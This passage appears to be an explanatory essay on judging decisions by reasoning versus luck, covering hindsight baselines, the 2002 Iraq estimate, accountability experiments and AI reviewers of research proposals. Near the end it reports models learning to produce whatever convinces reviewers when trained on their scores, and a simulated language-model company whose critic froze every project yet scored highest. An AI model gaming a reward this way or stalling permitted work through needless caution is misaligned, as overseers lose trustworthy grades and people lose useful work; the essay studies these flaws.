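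When nobody knows the probabilities of nature's moves, a program can try to learn them from experience. Pan and Schölkopf trained a neural network to sort what happened after each action into a small number of possible moves by nature, and tested the method on simplified Atari games. In games with random events, agents that corrected for both their own choices and nature's moves learned best, followed by those that corrected only for their own choices, then those that corrected for neither. In games without random events, correcting for nature's moves made no difference.

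### Hindsight baselines

A grader may also learn afterwards how favorable the conditions were. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who plays football with strangers. She plays badly, but her teammate Megan turns out to be very good and scores the winning goal.

Suppose a win is worth +1 and a loss −1. Before the game, Alice had no reason to expect more than an even chance of winning, so the ordinary baseline is 0 and her advantage for a win is +1. Training on that advantage would reinforce everything she did, including her mistakes. A hindsight baseline takes Megan's ability into account. If a team with Megan wins 90% of its games, the expected result is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and Alice's advantage for the win shrinks to 0.2. If they had lost, her advantage would have been −1.8.

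This is fair because Megan was equally good whatever Alice did. In general, to someone who already knows what the agent knew when it acted, the hindsight information must not reveal anything more about which action it took. Mesnard and colleagues prove that, under this condition, a hindsight baseline leaves the average training update correct and never makes the advantage noisier. An opponent's hidden information at the moment of the decision would qualify. A randomly assigned role would too, which is why *Game Arena* scores its social-deduction game, Werewolf, separately for each role.

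The half-time score would not qualify, since a good pass by Alice in the first half could have put her team ahead. If the baseline included the lead, the win would look expected and she would get little credit for the pass. In the extreme case, the information reveals which option the adviser chose. The baseline in the running example is then 0.5 for the gamble and 1 for the safe option, so a winning gamble scores +4.5, a losing one −0.5, and the safe option 0. These are the figures in the luck column, so this correction leaves only luck in the score.

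A baseline can still use hindsight information that only partly reveals the action. Mesnard and colleagues multiply the baseline by the action's original probability divided by its probability given the hindsight information, which restores the correct average. This works only if the information doesn't rule out any action the agent might have taken, and the multiplication can add enough noise to cancel the benefit.

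### When the correction is wrong

Wrong odds can do more damage than luck because they bias every score in the same direction. Suppose a grader believes that the gamble in the running example wins 30% of the time instead of 10%. The correction then gives every gamble its apparent expected value of 1.5, whether it won or lost, so the worse choice always outscores the safe option. Without the correction, a run of losing gambles would soon have raised doubts.

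The grader can catch this error by recording the luck that the method subtracts. That luck should average zero, so if an adviser seems unlucky year after year, the grader probably has the wrong odds. In this example the luck averages −1 per gamble (0.1 × 3.5 − 0.9 × 1.5), and about nine gambles would usually be enough to raise suspicion.

Another problem is that persistent good luck may be skill. Suppose a plan gains 10 if interest rates stay low and loses 10 if they rise. An adviser has worked out that the chance of low rates is 70%, so the plan is worth +4 on average. A grader who assumes even odds will attribute every gain and loss entirely to luck and score her at zero. The better an adviser is at forecasting events that the grader considers random, the more credit this kind of correction removes.

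An adviser's recommendation may also have changed the odds. Suppose a breakdown at a factory costs 100 and normally has a 5% chance of happening each year. One adviser recommends cutting maintenance, which raises the chance to 20%, so breakdowns now cost 20 a year on average. A grader who still assumes a 5% chance corrects for luck by adding 95 after each breakdown and subtracting 5 in each year without one. This adds an average of 0.2 × 95 − 0.8 × 5 = 15 a year, so the adviser appears to have cost the factory only 5 a year, the same as a careful adviser. This correction breaks the rule for hindsight information, since a breakdown is evidence about what the adviser recommended.

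Card games meet the conditions best, because everyone knows the odds and no honest player can change them. Simulators meet them too. An engineer can read the probabilities, and even the other side's reservation price, from the program, although the corrected grade is only as realistic as the simulator.

Markets partly meet the conditions. A small investor doesn't move the stock market, so a grader can subtract the market's return from the investor's, as the trading benchmarks did when they split returns into parts. This is fair if the investor's job is only to pick stocks. If the job includes deciding when to be in the market, the subtraction removes part of what the grader wants to measure. A fund large enough to move prices also influences part of the market return that the grader would subtract as luck.

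Wars and treaties rarely meet the conditions for subtracting luck, although a grader may be able to correct for one part of the result. Records of Channel weather could show roughly how much the weather helped the Normandy landings. The landings also succeeded partly because German commanders expected the main attack near Calais, but the Allies had worked hard to make them think so. Subtracting that as luck would deny the planners credit they had earned, and nobody knows how likely the deception was to succeed.

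## Grading one-off policy advice by its reasoning

Someone grading a recommendation on war, sanctions, a treaty or a regulation sees one result and can't see how the alternative would have turned out. Suppose a country has sent troops into a neighbor's territory, and an adviser recommends sanctions to make it withdraw. The adviser puts the chance of withdrawal at 35% with sanctions and 10% without. If the client values a withdrawal at 10 and the harm to itself from sanctions at 2, sanctions leave the client better off by (0.35 − 0.10) × 10 − 2 = 0.5 on average. A critic thinks sanctions would raise the chance to only 25%, which would leave the client worse off by 0.5 on average.

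The result does little to settle this disagreement. A grader who starts out undecided between the two should assign a 58% probability to the adviser being right if the troops withdraw (0.35 / (0.35 + 0.25)) and 46% if they stay (0.65 / (0.65 + 0.75)). To learn more, the grader has to examine why the adviser chose 35%.

### What analysts could have known about Iraq's weapons

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies jointly estimated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, and inspectors who searched the country afterwards found no stockpiles. The estimate was a serious failure if judged by that result.

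The prewar intelligence on Iraq's weapons was a mixture of good and bad work, judged by what the analysts could have known. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, had hidden a biological program from United Nations inspectors until 1995, and had obstructed inspections until the inspectors left in 1998. It had also destroyed most of its stocks in 1991, partly in secret, but few people outside the regime could be sure of that. The political scientist Robert Jervis concluded in his 2010 book on intelligence failures that the central judgment was wrong but reasonable. He thought better analysis would have made the agencies less certain but would not have led them to the truth.

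A careful reviewer could have spotted the excess certainty in 2002. The claim that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories rested heavily on one informant, code-named Curveball, whom German intelligence did not let the Americans question directly. Suppose an analyst starts with odds of 3 to 1 that a weapons program exists, then reads three reports, each twice as likely to appear if the program exists as if it doesn't. If the reports are independent, the odds rise to 24 to 1, or 96%. If all three repeat the same informant, the odds should only double, to 6 to 1, or 86%. This illustrates Jervis's point that correcting the mistake lowers confidence but doesn't change the conclusion.

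The estimate also contained dissents. The State Department's intelligence bureau doubted that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program, and Energy Department experts thought the aluminum tubes Iraq was buying were probably not for enriching uranium. A fair grade would take marks off for overconfidence and the handling of sources, but not for the fact that no weapons stockpiles were found.

The decision to invade needs a separate grade from the intelligence estimate, because even a high probability that Iraq had weapons doesn't establish that war is better than more inspections. The decision also came later. Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and made hundreds of visits without finding stockpiles, so by March 2003 the decision-makers had evidence that the analysts lacked when they wrote the estimate.

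In 2011, American officials had to judge whether Osama bin Laden was living in a walled compound in Pakistan. Their estimates of the probability ranged from about 40% to 95%. Michael Morell, the CIA's deputy director, told President Obama that the circumstantial case for Iraqi weapons had been stronger than this one. Bin Laden was there, and the raid that killed him became a famous success. Judging by results would therefore give the bin Laden assessment a higher mark than the mistaken Iraq assessment, even though the bin Laden evidence was weaker. The officials do deserve credit, though, for expressing their doubts to the president as numbers.

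### Whether voters punish bad luck

Presidents answer to voters, who mostly see results. An online experiment published in 2023 tested how much seeing results distorts elections when voters also know the odds. The 1,059 participants in Britain were in groups of three, each with an incumbent, a challenger and one voter. Each politician divided ten points between a safe policy and a risky one on the voter's behalf. In one version, the risky policy multiplied its points by 1.75 with probability 2/3, and in the other by 3.5 with probability 1/3. Otherwise, those points were lost. The incumbent's division took effect in the first term, and the voter then chose who would serve the second. Some voters learned the first result before voting, and others learned it afterwards.

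Voters punished incumbents for a bad result that had been unlikely. A bad result that had been likely made no significant difference, and incumbents did no better after a good result, likely or not, than when voters didn't yet know the result. Whether the politician took as much risk as the voter wanted mattered far more. Incumbents won 84.8% of the time when they were closer to the voter's preference than the challenger was, and 24.1% when they were further from it. The politicians took similar risks whether or not voters would see the result first.

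This is a much weaker bias than some research on politics describes. Earlier studies reported that voters punish politicians for droughts and shark attacks, although other researchers have disputed how robust those findings are. There is better evidence that voters react to economic conditions their leaders can hardly influence. In the experiment, voters saw exactly what the politician had chosen and knew that the rest of the outcome depended on chance. If most of the bias in real elections comes from voters who wrongly think a politician caused the result, publishing the odds and the reasons beforehand should remove much of it.

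I would not lean on the details, however.

Only 115 voters were in the version where a bad result was both unlikely and visible, so about 38 would have seen one. The regression analysis found no significant difference between the effects of bad and good results. The politicians also decided without feedback from earlier elections, and experienced ones might adapt more, as some agents did in Loewenfeld's bonus experiments.

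If advisers are blamed for a failed plan when they honestly called it likely to succeed, but not when they called it a long shot, they have a reason to understate a plan's chances. A grader who wants honest odds therefore has to record advisers' estimates and check them.

### Recording the decision

The record should list the options the adviser considered, the probability and value the adviser assigned to each important consequence, the reasons for those numbers, and what would change the adviser's mind. From the record of the sanctions decision, a reviewer can work out that sanctions are worthwhile only if they raise the chance of withdrawal by more than 2/10, or 20 percentage points. The adviser claims they would raise it by 25 points, so the reviewer can concentrate on testing that claim by asking how often similar sanctions have worked and why this case should differ.

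Writing such a record might take a day or two, which is little time for a decision as serious as going to war. The bigger problem is that a frank list of doubts is embarrassing if it leaks, so advisers may write a bland version for the file and share their real reasons only in conversation. The method depends on the recorded reasons being the ones that decided the matter, and on nobody editing them later.

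Several reviewers then grade the record without knowing the result, and each gives a score before they discuss it. Hiding the result stopped luck from affecting the punishments in Brownback and Kuhn's experiment. For policy advice, the easiest way to hide the result is to review the advice before the result occurs. An organizer can disguise the names and dates in an old case, but experts will still recognize a famous war.

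Whoever assembles an old file can also reveal the outcome through the choice of documents. Any account of the 2002 estimate written today has this problem, even a fair-minded one. Curveball is famous because the laboratories he described didn't exist. If they had, the doubts about him would get little attention.

### Checking predictions along the way

Some parts of an adviser's reasoning can be tested long before the final result. Suppose the case for sanctions depends on two neighboring countries joining within three months. The adviser puts the chance at 80% and the critic at 40%. If the neighbors stay out, a grader who was undecided between the two should now think there is a 75% chance that the critic is right (0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2)). The grader would learn much less from whether the troops eventually withdraw.

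Predictions like this also accumulate across recommendations. An adviser who makes only one decision about war in a career may still have a record of a hundred forecasts, though much of the same luck affects forecasts about the same crisis.

Someone has to word the questions precisely enough that they can be answered later, and then go back and answer them. The method also assumes that the questions bear on the decision. An adviser who chooses them alone can pick easy ones, so it is better to let a critic choose half and to compare both people's forecasts on the same list. Even then, if the government in the sanctions case imposes sanctions, nobody can find out whether the chance of withdrawal without them was 10%.

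### Replaying the decision

An engineer can supply the missing alternative by simulating the crisis many times with sanctions and many times without, then comparing the averages. Detecting the adviser's expected gain of 0.5 with the usual 80% chance would take about 1,000 runs of each option, because withdrawal is worth 10 and happens in a minority of runs either way. Language models playing the governments can produce that many runs, but human players can't, because each war game takes a room of experts at least a day.

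But the runs only reproduce the odds built into the simulator, which here are the designer's guess about sanctions. The rules can decide the result in human games too. During Millennium Challenge, a large American exercise in 2002, the retired general playing the enemy sank much of the American fleet early on. The organizers then restored the ships and restricted what he could do.

Replays are more useful for showing what a recommendation depends on. A reviewer can vary one assumption at a time and see where the recommendation changes, or let opposing players look for a response that the adviser overlooked. A single run that reveals such a response can improve the advice, even though it provides almost no evidence of how likely the response is.

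### Accountability for process and for results

Psychologists have tested whether people judge better when they expect to explain their reasoning or when they expect to be graded on their results. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, cite experiments from 1987 and 1996 in which accountability improved calibration, meaning that events people called 70% likely came closer to happening 70% of the time. In the 1996 work, by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates, calibration improved when people had to explain their procedure, but not when they were accountable only for accuracy.

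The advantage of process accountability seems to depend on the task. In 2011, de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga ran three experiments in which people predicted a quantity from several cues. People accountable for their process did better than people accountable for their outcomes when each cue added its own separate amount, but not when the effect of one cue depended on another. De Langhe's team argue that process accountability encourages people to work out a rule for each cue, which helps only if such rules exist. Cues often interact in strategic judgments. For example, a large army is reassuring if it belongs to an ally but alarming if it belongs to a rival, so it would be wrong to give "large army" a fixed number of points.

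Outcome accountability led to better forecasts than process accountability in the longest of these experiments. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters in a ten-month tournament to be accountable for their reasoning (the process group), their accuracy (the outcome group), both, or neither. On a rescaled error score, the process group did 0.098 worse than the outcome group, with a standard error of 0.021. For comparison, working in a team improved the score by 0.095. The group accountable for both did 0.037 worse than the outcome group, a difference that could be due to chance.

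Forecasters who used more of the reasoning guidelines tended to be more accurate, which suggests the guidelines were sound. But holding forecasters accountable for following the guidelines was less effective than holding them accountable for accuracy. One likely reason is that forecasters in a tournament get many results and can abandon a method that isn't working, whereas someone graded on method has less reason to do so.

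A tournament also differs from a decision about war, most importantly because its questions keep resolving. The experiment is therefore good evidence for grading an adviser's intermediate predictions by results, but poor evidence for grading the single decision that way. A client can grade the predictions by results and the decision by its reasoning, and the small gap between the hybrid and outcome groups suggests that this would lose little accuracy.

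### Box-ticking and shared blind spots

An adviser who knows the checklist can satisfy it without thinking any harder. If the record must contain three options, the adviser can add two absurd ones beside the favorite. If reviewers give credit for listing risks, advisers will list more of them. Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017) found in *Accountability Systems and Group Norms* that process accountability encouraged people to stick too closely to the rules, while outcome accountability encouraged them to stray too far. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a review of this research, describes a similar trade-off, with more control under process accountability and more innovation under outcome accountability.

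Graders can guard against padded lists by asking whether any of the rejected options could have won under probabilities that a sensible critic might hold. An option that loses under every plausible estimate is padding. In the sanctions example, doing nothing passes the test because it is the better choice if the critic's 25% is right.

Adding reviewers doesn't remove a prejudice they all share. Suppose 30% of the variation in a single reviewer's scores reflects the quality of the advice, 20% reflects a prejudice common to the whole profession, and 50% is specific to that reviewer. Averaging five reviewers' scores cuts the last part to 10% of the original variation, so quality accounts for 0.3 / 0.6, or half, of what remains. But the grader can't separate the prejudice from quality, and would calculate a reliability of 0.83 from how well the reviewers agree. Even with an unlimited number of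 reviewers, quality would account for only 60% of the variation. The remedy is to recruit reviewers who don't share the prejudice, which in 2002 would have meant giving more weight to the dissenting agencies.

Politics can also influence the choice of grading method. Tetlock, Vieider and colleagues (2013) found that conservative managers preferred outcome accountability and liberal ones preferred process accountability when the policy area was unspecified. The split widened for public schools and reversed for affirmative action. A government might naturally grade its friends on their reasoning and its opponents on their results, so it should choose the method before it knows whose advice it will review.

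### Whether reviewers can recognize good proposals

All of this assumes that expert reviewers know good advice when they see it. Research proposals offer a test, since a reviewer has to judge them before anyone has done the work. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 proposals written by a language model, with four researchers on each. The researchers worked alone at first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured how often a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched those of the researchers in the other pair, where guessing would match about half the time:

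| Researcher's stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgments | 53% | 49% |

Discussion did not raise agreement overall. It helped only in the fewer than a fifth of comparisons where the researchers ended up strongly confident. When Baig's team narrowed these to comparisons with a gap of at least two points on the five-point scale, agreement rose to 83%, though fewer than 20 comparisons remained. Experts seem able to recognize a large difference in quality when they feel sure of it, and to do little better than chance on the rest.

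In the recorded discussions, about a quarter of the disagreements arose because someone had misread the proposal or didn't know of earlier work, which a conversation can fix. In 23% of cases the researchers made different predictions, such as how widely a technique would work, and in 21% they put different weights on importance, novelty and feasibility. Policy reviewers would presumably disagree for the same reasons, and with higher stakes.

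The researchers had 90 minutes for each batch of 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal, followed by an hour of discussion. A commenter on the LessWrong summary of *TASTE* objected that this isn't enough time to form a considered opinion. That seems right, and a panel reviewing advice on a treaty should take much longer, though more time would not resolve a disagreement about what matters.

### AI reviewers

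Baig's team tested language models on the 92 pairs of proposals where a confident researcher had seen a clear difference. They estimate that experienced researchers would match these labels 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60%, but only at its highest reasoning effort; at low effort it matched 48%. With 92 pairs, guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, and every other model scored in that range. The scores are also less certain than they would be with 92 independent comparisons, because the pairs come from only 50 proposals, some of which appear in up to ten pairs.

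These scores measure agreement with a small group of researchers, so a model that disagreed might sometimes have been right. But the models did make some clear errors. Swapping the order of two proposals moved some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much credit to proposals that answered the original question closely, even though their instructions, like the researchers', warned against this. Hiding the question improved accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. Anyone using an AI reviewer on policy advice should present each pair in both orders and check whether the model is rewarding good strategy or just close answers to the question.

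Models do much better on tasks graded by experiment. In *TasteVal* (2026), the best model beat human experts at designing experiments, although the experts had studied the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand and the model was compared with the best human attempt at each task. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar divide in political economy. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. Choosing a policy is more like choosing a question than designing a study, so skill at designing studies is weak evidence that a model can review strategy.

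Polished writing makes the problem worse. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had AI agents write more than 90,000 research proposals based on the literature up to 2025 and compared them with what researchers went on to publish in 2026. In blinded expert review, the AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and trailed furthest in expected success. A reviewer who is swayed by clear writing will overrate such proposals. Using the reviewers' scores as a training reward increases the danger, because the model then learns to produce whatever convinces them. Anthropic cites an argument by Bowkis and colleagues that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because flawed human judgment lets their errors pass.

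When an AI reviewer is trained on cases where the answer has since become clear, the labels partly reflect luck. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026) used three models from different families to compare pairs of research proposals. The models saw the same evidence about what happened after both proposals, and a majority vote decided which had been better. Much of the luck in such labels may average out over thousands of research proposals, but it won't over a few dozen wars and treaties. A majority vote is unlikely to correct for it, because judges who see the same lucky outcome will tend to agree.

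### A judge that knew how history turned out

*Frontier Autolab* (Ghosh, September 2026) ran into several of these problems. In the study, language models managed a simulated company through nine periods between 1990 and 2040. In each period, three departments read a dated briefing and proposed two strategies each, a Red Team criticized the proposals, and a chief executive chose what the company would build. For the six periods from 1990 to 2020, a judge then described what had actually happened and scored the decision from 0 to 10 on five counts: recognizing the coming technology, timing, choice of what to build, willingness to change, and freedom from hindsight. The same model played the company and the judge.

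The judge also wrote the next briefing. The briefing was supposed to include only facts from before the period began, but the choice of facts can still point to the answer. One 1990 briefing highlighted a 1989 proposal for linked documents at CERN, the physics laboratory. That proposal became the World Wide Web, but a real executive in 1990 would have had to pick it out of thousands.

Scores rose over time in all four runs, but this may be because the models recalled more about recent technology rather than because they learned. Within runs, periods with higher total scores tended to have lower marks for freedom from hindsight (correlation −0.58).

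Ghosh's main finding about strategy has a similar weakness. In all 24 historical periods, the judge rated the company's recognition of the coming technology above its choice of what to build. Ghosh compares this to real firms that see a change coming and stay close to what they already do. That may be true of these simulated firms, but the departments made six proposals and the chief executive made one choice, so a judge who knew the answer had six chances to find it in the memos and only one in the decision.

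One company's Red Team set numerical conditions for abandoning every project, and the board adopted them all. The company ran small manual trials for fifty simulated years and never built a product. It still got the highest average score for the historical periods, 66.0 out of 100, because its marks for avoiding hindsight averaged 7.33, compared with 5.17 to 6.00 for the others. A company that says little about the future has few chances to reveal knowledge of it. When the other four items are added up the same way for every company, the cautious one comes last, with 51.3 points out of 80 against 51.7, 52.0 and 54.0.

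Four runs of two models are too few to show how often a harsh critic paralyzes an organization, especially as the later runs probably had access to records of the first. But the scoring would be flawed however many runs there were, and a human panel could easily repeat the flaw by giving marks for hedging. Ghosh recommends keeping whoever writes the briefing separate from the judge, reporting hindsight separately from performance, testing on invented histories or events after the model's training data, and deciding in advance how the rubric treats caution. For a policy panel, the last of these means deducting points for missed opportunities at the same rate as for mistakes. If the available evidence favored sanctions by 0.5, advising against them should lose as many points as recommending sanctions with an expected loss of 0.5.
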